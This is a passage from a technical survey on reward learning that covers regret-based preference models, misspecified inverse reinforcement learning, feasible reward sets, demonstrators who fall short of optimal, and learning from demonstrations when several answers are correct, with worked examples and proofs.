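where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward obtainable from situation $s$ onwards. The car speeding towards the wall has high regret because its end value is terrible.

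Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to identify the best policies, even if people never make mistakes. Partial return gives no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one is equally likely to give a win or −10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so their rankings cannot show whether the risk is worth taking. A person who judges by regret would rank the risky action above the safe one only when the win is 11. They would do so even for a clip in which the gamble lost, because they are judging the decision. The information about strength then comes from the person's own assessment of the gamble.

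Even with noise in the model, choices based on partial return don't always determine which behavior is best. If a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry, but adding two points to every step would make it best never to arrive. This change doesn't affect the difference in partial return between clips of equal length, so the choice rates stay the same. The positive result of Skalse and colleagues avoids this problem by including clips of different lengths.

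To see which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average log loss was 0.62 for partial return, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing. The partial return model typically gave the person's answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model more often learned a reward that led to near-optimal driving when trained on about 18 to 90 preferences, but both models always learned one when trained on a few hundred or more.

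Judging regret requires knowing the best course of action, and people may be wrong about it. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead use the partial return plus the future reward that the person expects, and learn those expectations separately from the reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the person's goals even when the expectations are wrong. *SP3O* (2026) also has people look beyond the clip without requiring them to know the best behaviour.

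Other researchers have changed how they collect the feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge by either partial return or regret, and their answers then fitted the chosen model better. When the volunteers moved to a new game, the training in partial return still worked but the training in regret did not, perhaps because it was too tiring. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people about whole runs instead of clips, which leaves them less to imagine. Most feedback on language models concerns a single response, where the rival accounts make nearly the same predictions. The dispute will matter more as people compare long runs by AI agents.

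### How much a wrong model costs

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study whether a learner that is wrong about how people act can still infer a reward close to the true one from their demonstrations. If the true reward $r$ leads people to behave as $g(r)$, and the learner assumes they behave as $f(r)$, it infers some $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r)=g(r)$.

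Suppose a person at a junction turns right, the better direction, 90% of the time and left by mistake the other 10%. A strict learner that assumes every demonstrated action is optimal infers that both directions are equally good. A learner that assumes Bradley-Terry errors infers that right is better, even if the person's errors follow a different curve. Skalse and Abate prove that this second learner finds the best policies whenever people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. The strict learner isn't robust to any departure from its assumption. Their analysis covers learners that return one reward fitting the behaviour exactly, so it doesn't rule out a learner that keeps a set of rewards and allows for some error.

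The soft learner is much less robust to errors in its model of human error when it has to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best ones. In that case, only the value of $\beta$ can be wrong. So a rough model may be enough to find the best action, but judging how much worse the others are requires a nearly correct one.

Both learners are vulnerable to a wrong *discount factor*, the rate at which people value later rewards less than earlier ones. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. They prove that any mistake in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, because some changes in reward cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. The same is true of mistakes about how actions affect the world.

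Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. With $\beta=1$, a person whose reward favours A by a thousandth of a point picks A 50.025% of the time, and a person whose reward favours B by the same amount picks A 49.975% of the time. The proof relies on rewards that leave people nearly indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such rewards. These are worst cases, and the problem may be less severe in practice. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the learned reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

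## The set of rewards that explain a demonstration

A learner can keep every reward that fits a demonstration instead of returning only one. It can also allow for demonstrations that are slightly worse than the best behaviour.

### Every reward that makes the expert optimal

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for rewards that would make a given policy, usually a skilled person's, the best. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the conditions such a reward must meet. In every state, the expert's action must bring at least as much total reward as any other action, assuming the expert's policy is followed afterwards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, shows that when the reward depends only on the state, the immediate reward is the same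 for every action and cancels out, so the comparison depends only on where each action leads.

Many rewards meet these conditions, including a reward of zero for everything. Ng and Russell treated this as a defect and suggested rules of thumb for picking the reward that best separates the expert's policy from others. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, made the whole set the thing to estimate. This *feasible reward set* is the consistent set for demonstrations. They show that it contains exactly the rewards of the form

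$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') - \zeta(s,a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. $V$ can be any function of the state. The penalty $\zeta$ is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the rest.

For example, suppose an expert in a hall walks to the kitchen and stays there, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each row of the table is one choice of $V$ and $\zeta$, with the reward that results:

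| $V$ (hall, kitchen) | $\zeta$ (stay in hall, leave kitchen) | Walk to kitchen | Stay in hall | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 0.9, 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9, 10 | 0.1, 1.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward is for being in the kitchen. Under the second, staying in the hall gives an immediate reward of 0.8 and walking gives none, but walking is still better because the kitchen gives more reward from then on. The third penalises anything the expert doesn't do, and the fourth is the same for everything. All four explain the demonstration, because it shows that staying in the hall is no better than walking, but not how much worse it is.

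A learner has to estimate what the expert does and where actions lead. Metelli and colleagues bound how much errors in either estimate can change the set of rewards that explain the demonstration. They want every reward in the true set to be close to one in the estimated set, and vice versa. To keep the true rewards, the learner must know one action that the expert takes in each state, but to exclude false ones it must know all of them, which is harder when several actions are equally good.

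*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves a minimum number of samples that any method needs to estimate the set. Halving the allowed error multiplies this minimum by four, and doubling the length of the task multiplies it by eight. The minimum also grows with the number of states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) reports that no earlier algorithm for estimating the set could handle large state spaces.

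### Occupancy measures

The feasible set has the same geometry as the half-spaces for comparisons once we describe behaviour by how often it does each thing. A policy's *occupancy measure* $d(s,a)$ is the share of its time that it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less:

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\mathbf{1}\{s_h=s,\ a_h=a\}\right]$$

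The expert in the hall spends 0.1 of the time walking and 0.9 staying in the kitchen. Someone who never leaves the hall spends all of the time staying there. A policy's average reward, written $r\cdot d$, is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Under the second reward in the table, the expert earns 0.9 and the person who never leaves the hall 0.8.

The expert, with occupancy measure $d_E$, is optimal if $r\cdot(d_E-d)\ge 0$ for every occupancy measure $d$ that some policy can produce. Each inequality restricts $r$ to a half-space, as a comparison does, and a demonstration gives one inequality for every alternative policy. A grid with 400 squares and five actions has about $10^{280}$ policies that always take the same action in the same square, so no computer can list them.

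Linear programming avoids the list by adding an unknown ceiling $v(s)$ on what anyone could earn from each state. A reward is feasible if some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)\ -\ r\cdot d_E\ \le\ 0$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The first line makes $v$ a genuine ceiling, and the second requires the expert to reach it. For the grid, this takes about 2,000 inequalities.

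These constraints limit which rewards are possible, whereas *inverse constraint learning* takes the reward as known and looks for hidden limits on behaviour. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their learner infers that behaviour is forbidden if it would have earned more reward but the expert avoided it. With only one task, such a learner tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, so they combine demonstrations of several tasks.

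### What recorded data can settle

Metelli and colleagues' definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, even those the expert never enters. Recordings can't show what the expert would do in those states. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the expert earn as much reward as possible from the usual starting point.

The feasible set still depends on where untried actions would have led, so Lazzati and colleagues estimate two sets. The inner set contains the rewards that explain the expert wherever those actions lead, and the outer set contains the rewards that explain the expert for at least one possibility. With limited data, their algorithm PIRLO makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger, so that the feasible set very probably lies between them. This guarantee requires extra data, and the amount can grow with the sixth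 power of the number of steps. A designer can use PIRLO to check whether a proposed reward explains the expert, though the data may not be enough to tell.

The inner set is of little use if all the recordings are of the expert. Suppose nobody has ever stayed in the hall, so the learner can't rule out that staying leads to the kitchen too. Under the second reward in the table, staying would then earn $0.8 + 0.9\times 10 = 9.8$ in total and walking only 9, so the learner can't be sure that this reward explains the expert. *Offline Inverse RL* proves that under every reward in the inner set, the expert's action earns at least as much immediately as any alternative. This excludes all explanations in which the expert gives something up now to gain more later, so the learner can do little more than copy the expert's actions.

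Recordings of people trying other actions solve the problem. It is also less serious for a language model writing a single answer, because the result of adding a word to a text is known in advance.

### Two hunters and one observed outcome

With several agents, the best action for each depends on what the others do. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies demonstrations that form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Its main example is a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each earns 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently.

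If we see both hunters choose stag, we learn only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs when the other hunter chooses hare could be anything. One feasible set of payoffs makes stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Another makes it stable for one to hunt stag and the other hare. Neither set has the real game's second equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. This kind of ambiguity doesn't arise with a single agent, because all of its optimal policies earn the same reward.

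Freihaut and Ramponi respond by assuming that the hunters choose noisily. If the reliability parameter $\beta$ is 0.5 for one hunter and 1 for the other, the first hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Since we know the payoffs are symmetric, we can infer from these rates that stag is about 3 points better when the other hunter hunts stag, and hare is about 1 point better when the other hunts hare. As with comparisons, the noise lets us infer how strong the preferences are.

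They also rely on there being enough noise to leave only one equilibrium. If both hunters had $\beta = 5$, almost always hunting stag and almost never hunting stag would both be equilibria. Even with noise, the choice rates generally reveal only each action's average payoff against the other player's mix of actions. The number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of players because the number of joint actions does. For example, five players with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state.

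### Demonstrators who all fall short

The feasible set for an optimal expert is little help if nobody is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from several imperfect demonstrators. For demonstrator $k$, the designer declares a bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far the person's average reward falls below the best possible. A reward is feasible if

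$$\max_{d}\ r\cdot d\ -\ r\cdot d_k\ \le\ \varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

The left side is demonstrator $k$'s *shortfall* under $r$. In the linear program, $\varepsilon_k$ replaces the zero in the last inequality. The learner keeps the rewards that lie in every demonstrator's feasible set. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, because otherwise halving every reward would halve every shortfall.

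Suppose there is one state with three actions, a, b and c. The first demonstrator takes a and b equally often and the second takes a and c equally often. The designer declares $\varepsilon = 0.06$ for both.

| Reward for a, b, c | Shortfall of the first | Shortfall of the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | remains |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | ruled out |
| equal | 0 | 0 | remains |
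| 0.26, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.055 | 0.055 | remains |

If b were the only good action, the second demonstrator would be further from the best than the constraints allow. The constraints don't determine whether a, the action both demonstrators take, is the best choice or a shared mistake. But under every reward that satisfies them, a is at most 0.12 worse than the best action.

Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues show that the set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's $\varepsilon$ is smaller than their largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. With only the first demonstrator, the set includes the reward (0.44, 0.56, 0). The second demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is 0.34, their largest under any reward in the set, so adding them shrinks the set for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.34.

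A simpler test is sufficient but not necessary for the set to shrink. The new $\varepsilon$ passes if it is below the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs nobody has shown before, divided by the number of pairs already shown. The second demonstrator spends half the time on c, and the first has shown two actions, so the threshold is 0.25. The test is much harder to pass in larger problems. If 200 pairs have already been shown and a new demonstrator spends a quarter of the time on new ones, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.00125 to pass.

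### How close the set gets to the truth

Suppose $d^*$ is the behaviour of an unobserved, truly optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the *gap*, the largest shortfall of $d^*$ under any reward still in the set. If $a$ is the best action in the example, the gap is 0.12. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the declared bounds are correct for every reward the designer hopes to keep.

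The first theorem covers demonstrators whose behaviour is close to optimal. It applies to any weighted average of the demonstrators, with occupancy measure $d$ and the same weighted average $\varepsilon$ of their bounds:

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ \|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon$$

The first term adds up the differences in time spent on each action in each state. If a demonstrator takes action $a$ 98% of the time and action $b$ 2% of the time, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the gap is at most 0.05. For the two demonstrators in the example, the bound is 1.06, which is no use because the gap can never exceed 1.

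The second theorem doesn't need anyone to behave like $d^*$. It guarantees a gap of at most $\delta$ if, for every reward $\tilde r$ under which $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$, we can find a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ that meet three conditions:

- $d^*$ is optimal under $r'$.
- Demonstrator $k$'s shortfall under $r'$ is at most $\varepsilon_k$ and within $\delta$ of it.
- $\tilde r$ puts $d^*$ further ahead of demonstrator $k$ than $r'$ does.

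Under $\tilde r$, demonstrator $k$ is then more than $\varepsilon_k-\delta$ behind $d^*$, and $d^*$ is more than $\delta$ behind the best. Demonstrator $k$ is therefore more than $\varepsilon_k$ behind the best, so the constraint rules out $\tilde r$.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose $\tilde r$ gives all its reward to one action that $d^*$ never takes. No behaviour earns less than $d^*$ under $\tilde r$, so $\tilde r$ never ranks $d^*$ above another behaviour, while $r'$ never ranks it below one. The third condition therefore fails, and the theorem applies only if $\delta$ is large enough to exempt $\tilde r$. In the three-action example, this requires $\delta = 1$, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

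The gap also has a lower bound. If we start from equal rewards and shift 6% of the total to b, we get about (0.313, 0.373, 0.313). Neither demonstrator's shortfall exceeds 0.06, so this reward remains in the set, and a falls 0.06 short under it. The same construction shows that, in general, the gap can't be smaller than the smallest declared $\varepsilon$ if some policy can spend at least that share of its time on an action that $d^*$ never takes. Covering more actions therefore can't bring the gap close to zero unless someone also has a very small $\varepsilon$.

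### Where a single fit goes wrong

Kim and colleagues also prove that two standard estimators can have a constant error even on data that make the bound in their first theorem arbitrarily small. One is *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the exponential formula for noisy choices to future reward and fits the reward by maximum likelihood.

Suppose there are two actions. One demonstrator takes the right action 99% of the time and has $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Another 27 always take the wrong one and have $\varepsilon = 1$, which allows for the worst possible behavior. Their constraints rule out no rewards, and under the good demonstrator's constraint, the wrong action's reward can exceed the right action's by at most about 0.01. But if the designer instead uses a maximum-entropy fit, with $\beta = 10$ for the good demonstrator and $\beta = 1$ for the others, the wrong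 action's reward comes out higher by at least 0.5.

The cause is a wrong noise model. Setting $\beta = 1$ assumes that the poor demonstrators usually favour the better action, but they never take it. With $\beta = 0$, the fit would ignore them. The proof covers any fixed $\beta$ above zero, but smaller values require more poor demonstrators, about 200 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The other estimator fits Bradley-Terry to rankings of demonstrators. In the counterexample, one demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take a middling one, and one always takes the worst. The data contain only three comparisons, which rank each of the first three demonstrators above the last. Two of these comparisons favour the middling action, so the fit gives it all the reward. If the data also ranked the optimal demonstrator above each of the two middling ones, the fit would give all the reward to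 the best action instead. The optimal demonstrator has $\varepsilon = 0$, which is enough for the constraint method.

### Removing uninformative rewards

A reward that is the same for every action satisfies every constraint because nobody falls short under it. Kim and colleagues suggest two kinds of extra constraint. The first requires every action that no demonstrator has taken to fall below the ceiling $v$ by some margin. With a margin of 0.2 and a smallest $\varepsilon$ of 0.06, a policy that spends half its time on such actions must have a shortfall of at least 0.04. This constraint has no effect in the three-action example, where each action has been taken by at least one demonstrator, and it could rule out the true reward if the best action is one that nobody tried.

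The second uses known differences between demonstrators. If the first demonstrator is better than the second by at least 0.02, b must be worth at least 0.04 more than c, which rules out equal rewards. Such differences add up along a chain of demonstrators.

A lower bound on a shortfall would also exclude equal rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a feasible set for an expert whose shortfall from optimal has known lower and upper bounds. But the rewards that meet a lower bound don't generally form a convex set, so a single linear program can't describe them.

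Many rewards usually satisfy the constraints, and Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the average demonstrator outperforms a poor baseline policy by the most. If the baseline in the example picks actions at random, the chosen reward is about (0.413, 0.293, 0.293). This makes a the best action, which the constraints alone didn't imply. The rule favours a because both demonstrators take it often, which is close to the assumption behind maximum likelihood. If the true reward is (0.26, 0.37, 0.37), taking a yields 0.11 less reward than the best action.

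### Portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent elsewhere. In one set of tests, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other set, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, different from the others'. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

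| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When the demonstrators had one portal each, the feasible-set method combined what they knew, while maximum entropy hardly improved. The final 0.043 is below the declared $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. This doesn't contradict the lower bound on the gap, because the experiment tests one chosen reward, not the worst in the set. But the measure is lenient, since rewards that are all equal would score a perfect zero. Regret would have been a better test. The experiment also used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ for everyone, so neither method had information about who was more skilled.

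The second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that need up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five scripted demonstrators named one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment measured how often the model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, the rate was 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

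The feasible-set method was helped by its baseline, an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. The demonstrators' answers differed from this baseline only in the correct tool names. Maximum entropy had no such help, so it is unclear how much of the feasible-set method's advantage came from the constraints.

### Who can supply ε

The method replaces a model of human error with one number for each person, an upper bound on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. Comparing demonstrators with each other gives only a lower bound. If one person does better than another by 0.05, the second is at least 0.05 short of the best possible, but may be further short. The upper bound depends on the best behaviour available, which perhaps nobody has seen.

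The most trustworthy estimate of how far a person falls short probably comes from testing them on similar tasks with known answers. A company could give its annotators problems that a program can check, measure how far each annotator falls short, and assume that the result carries over to problems the program can't check. People could also estimate their own shortfall, but they would have to express it in units of a reward that nobody knows yet. On a grid with 2,000 state-action pairs, rewards that sum to 1 average 0.0005, so few people would know whether a limit of 0.1 is strict or lenient.

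When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large values and lowering them gradually while watching performance on validation data. This works if there is a reliable measure of performance, but designers often learn rewards from people because they don't have one.

If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the set stays larger than necessary, but if it is too small, the set can exclude the true reward without any warning. Suppose the true reward in the example is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the designer declares 0.04 instead of 0.06. Both demonstrators fall short by 0.05, so the learner rules out the true reward. Even lowering $\varepsilon$ to zero leaves equal rewards in the set, so the linear program always has a solution and the designer sees no error. Information about differences between demonstrators can expose the mistake. If we know that the first is better than the second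 by 0.02, then declaring the second less than 0.02 short of the best leaves the set empty, and the designer learns that one of the two claims is wrong.

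## Demonstrations when several answers are correct

Many questions have several correct answers, and a written demonstration shows just one of them. A proof can be worded in many ways, and very different programs can pass the same tests.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that must give one correct answer to each new question. It doesn't have to list the other correct answers or copy the habits of whoever wrote the demonstrations. They argue that developers want the same thing from supervised fine-tuning.

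### A simple reward or a simple demonstrator

In the basic version, the true reward gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. A reward *accepts* an answer if it gives that answer 1. The demonstrator shows only answers that the true reward accepts.

No learner can succeed without assuming something about where the demonstrations come from. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy is on a known list. Maximum likelihood then works well. With a million policies on the list, about 10,500 demonstrations are enough to reduce the error to 1% with 95% confidence.

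Joshi and colleagues think this assumes too much. The list would have to describe how particular students write solutions to maths problems, when we only need to know what makes a solution correct. They instead assume that the true reward is on a known list of rewards, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

If demonstrations are always correct, assuming a list of rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a list of policies. We can turn any policy into a reward that accepts every answer the policy might produce, so a million policies become at most a million rewards. Converting rewards into policies can make the list far longer. Suppose a single reward accepts three answers to each of 20 questions. Even if we only allow demonstrators who choose evenly from some of the correct answers to each question, there are $7^{20}$ possible policies, or about 80 quadrillion.

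The gap is widest when every answer to every question is correct. A learner that knows this needs no demonstrations to answer correctly. But if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations will let it reproduce how often a particular person gives each answer.

### Two rewards that fit every demonstration

Suppose there are two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two rewards on the list. The narrow reward accepts only 0, and the broad reward accepts both. The narrow reward is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0. The broad reward also accepts 0, so it stays in the consistent set no matter how many demonstrations there are.

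A learner that picks any reward consistent with the data, and then any answer that reward accepts, may pick the broad reward and answer 1 every time. The data never contradict the broad reward, even though it is wrong about every question. In ordinary classification with a finite list of candidates, the data eventually contradict a bad candidate.

Maximum likelihood has the same problem. If we allow every policy that sticks to answers accepted by one of the two rewards, the best fit gives 0 on the questions in the data and can do anything on the others. With 10,000 equally common questions and 100 demonstrations, the fit may be right on only 1% of questions. More demonstrations don't help in general, because the pool of questions could always be much larger.

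Supervised fine-tuning need not fail in this way. The fit that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood as the one that fails, and a neural network trained on a long run of 0s would very probably go on answering 0. But the good result then depends on an assumption about policies, namely how the network generalises. Knowing that the true reward is on a short list isn't enough to justify the method.

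An obvious fix is to assume the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers. Each demonstration of 0 then has probability one under the narrow reward and one half under the broad reward. After ten such demonstrations, the narrow reward is 1,024 times as likely as the broad one, and the learner answers 0, which is correct under both.

Joshi and colleagues show that this repair can fail just as badly. Suppose two rewards for a single question share one accepted answer. Reward A accepts the shared answer and 99 others. Reward B, the true one, accepts the shared answer and 100 different others. The demonstrator always gives the shared answer. Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under A and 1/101 under B, so maximum likelihood picks A. After 1,000 demonstrations, the data are about 21,000 times as likely under A as under B. The learner then chooses evenly among A's answers and is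 right 1% of the time, whereas repeating the demonstrated answer would always be right.

The learner becomes falsely confident because it uses a wrong model of how a person chooses among good answers, much as a wrong model of human error misleads a learner that fits comparisons. Treating the demonstrations as constraints avoids this because both rewards remain possible. But the learner still has to choose an answer when several rewards are possible, and picking one of those rewards arbitrarily is no better.

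### A majority vote among the remaining rewards

In both examples, one answer is correct under every remaining reward, so the learner should give that answer. When no such answer exists, the learner could use the majority rule, which discards every reward under which any demonstration is incorrect and picks the answer that is correct under the most remaining rewards.

To count mistakes, suppose questions arrive one at a time. The learner answers each one, then sees a correct answer written by the demonstrator. Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right.

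If some answer is correct under all the remaining rewards, the learner gives such an answer and can't be wrong, because the true reward is among them. Otherwise, whatever the demonstrator shows is incorrect under at least one remaining reward, which the learner discards. So each mistake removes at least one reward from the list. The true reward is never removed, so if the list starts with $|R|$ rewards, the learner makes at most $|R|-1$ mistakes.

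This guarantee is very weak, and the rule can do about that badly. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the true reward accepts only answer 1 to every question. Each question also has a pair of misleading rewards, which accept only 0 on that question and both answers on every other question. On each new question, every remaining reward except the true one accepts 0, and every remaining reward except that question's pair accepts 1, so 0 wins by one vote. The demonstrator then shows 1, which eliminates only the pair. With a million rewards, the learner makes 499,999 mistakes in a row.

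In ordinary classification, a majority vote does far better because each wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. Here, a reward that accepted the learner's wrong answer may also accept the demonstrated one, so the demonstration may not rule it out.

### Doubling the rewards that were let down

Joshi and colleagues fix this with a small change. Every reward starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. When the demonstration arrives, the learner updates the weights:

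- If a reward rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight becomes zero.
- If it accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
- If it accepts both, its weight stays the same.

This rule makes at most $\log_2|R|$ mistakes. For a million rewards, that is 19.

The proof takes a few lines. Sort the rewards by which of the two answers they accept, and write down the total weight of each group before and after the update:

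| The reward accepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| both answers | $a$ | $a$ |
| only the learner's answer | $b$ | 0 |
| only the demonstrated answer | $c$ | $2c$ |
| neither | $d$ | 0 |

The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so $a+b \ge a+c$, and therefore $b \ge c$. The new total is $a+2c$, which is at most $a+b+c$, so the total weight, which starts at $|R|$, never grows.

Now look at the true reward. It accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true reward rejects the learner's answer and its weight doubles. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so

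$$2^M \le |R|, \qquad M \le \log_2 |R|$$

The doubling rule makes at most two mistakes on the sequence where the majority rule makes 499,999. After the first mistake, the true reward has weight 2 and the vote on the next question is tied. If the tie is broken in favor of the wrong answer, that is the second mistake, and the true reward's weight rises to 4. Answer 1 then wins every later vote.

It may seem odd to double a reward's weight without knowing whether the learner's answer was wrong. But the weights don't measure how plausible each reward is. They keep track of how often the learner's answers would have been wrong if that reward were the true one, so that no remaining reward gets neglected for long. The guarantee holds for every reward that fits the demonstrations, and therefore for the true one, although the learner may never find out which one that is. In the example with the narrow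 and broad rewards, it answers 0 every time and never needs to decide between them. (Syed and Schapire obtained a similar method from a game between a learner and an opponent in 2007.)

The rule also works with a fixed batch of demonstrations. The learner goes through the batch once, records its weights at every step, and answers each new question with the weights from a randomly chosen step. Its expected error is at most the number of mistakes divided by the number of demonstrations, so with a million rewards and 1,900 demonstrations it is at most 1%. The bound doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct.

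The doubling rule stores a weight for every reward, and a reward model with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ rewards. No computer could store that many weights, although the mistake bound would still be finite, at up to 32 million. Joshi and colleagues hope for a practical approximation but leave open how to build one. They also give no experiments, so it is unknown whether anything like the doubling rule would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

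### Demonstrators who are sometimes wrong

If a demonstrator can make mistakes, setting a weight to zero is dangerous, because one bad answer could remove the true reward. Joshi and colleagues therefore have a softer version, which also handles rewards between 0 and 1. For each reward, let $u$ be how far the learner's answer falls short of the best possible answer, and $v$ how far the demonstrated answer does. The learner multiplies the weight by

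$$(1+\gamma)^{u}\,(1-\gamma)^{v}$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$ and right-or-wrong answers, this is the doubling rule. With $\gamma=0.5$, a reward that accepts the learner's answer but rejects the demonstrated one loses half its weight instead of all of it.

The learner now aims to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, since it may have no way of doing better. If $\Delta$ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible answers on average, then after $m$ demonstrations the learner is behind the demonstrator by something of the order of

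$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|R|}{m}}+\frac{\log|R|}{m}$$

With a perfect demonstrator, the square root disappears, and halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes about twice as many demonstrations. It can take four times as many when the demonstrator is imperfect.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner that gives one answer cannot avoid needing these extra demonstrations. The proof uses a question with two possible answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer slightly more than half the time, say 52%. To match the demonstrator's accuracy, the learner has to work out which answer is more common, and it needs about 1,700 demonstrations to get this right 95% of the time. If the demonstrator is right only 51% of the time, it needs about 6,800.

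A learner that may return two answers can give both a and b. One of them is sure to be correct, so the learner doesn't need to estimate anything. Chakraborty and Ma show that, in general, once the learner may return two answers and get credit for the better one, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, however poor the demonstrator is. For a million rewards, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, their bound is about 7,000 demonstrations with two answers and about 2,800 with ten.

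Joshi and colleagues had already found a smaller benefit for perfect demonstrators. If the learner gives $k$ answers and multiplies neglected weights by $k+1$ instead of doubling them, all $k$ answers are wrong on at most $\log_{k+1}|R|$ questions. With nine answers and a million rewards, that is at most six questions.

Extra answers help when something can check them, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker. Without a check, someone still has to make the difficult choice between a and b. The comparison also favors the learner, because it uses the best of the learner's several attempts but only one attempt from the demonstrator.

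Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter goal for cases where several rewards reasonably describe what people want. A single policy must then match the demonstrator under every reward on the list. The number of demonstrations needed still grows as $1/\varepsilon$ with two or more answers. But when the target error $\varepsilon$ is small, going from two answers to ten may no longer help, because the full factor of $\log|R|$ returns.

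### When demonstrations reveal too little

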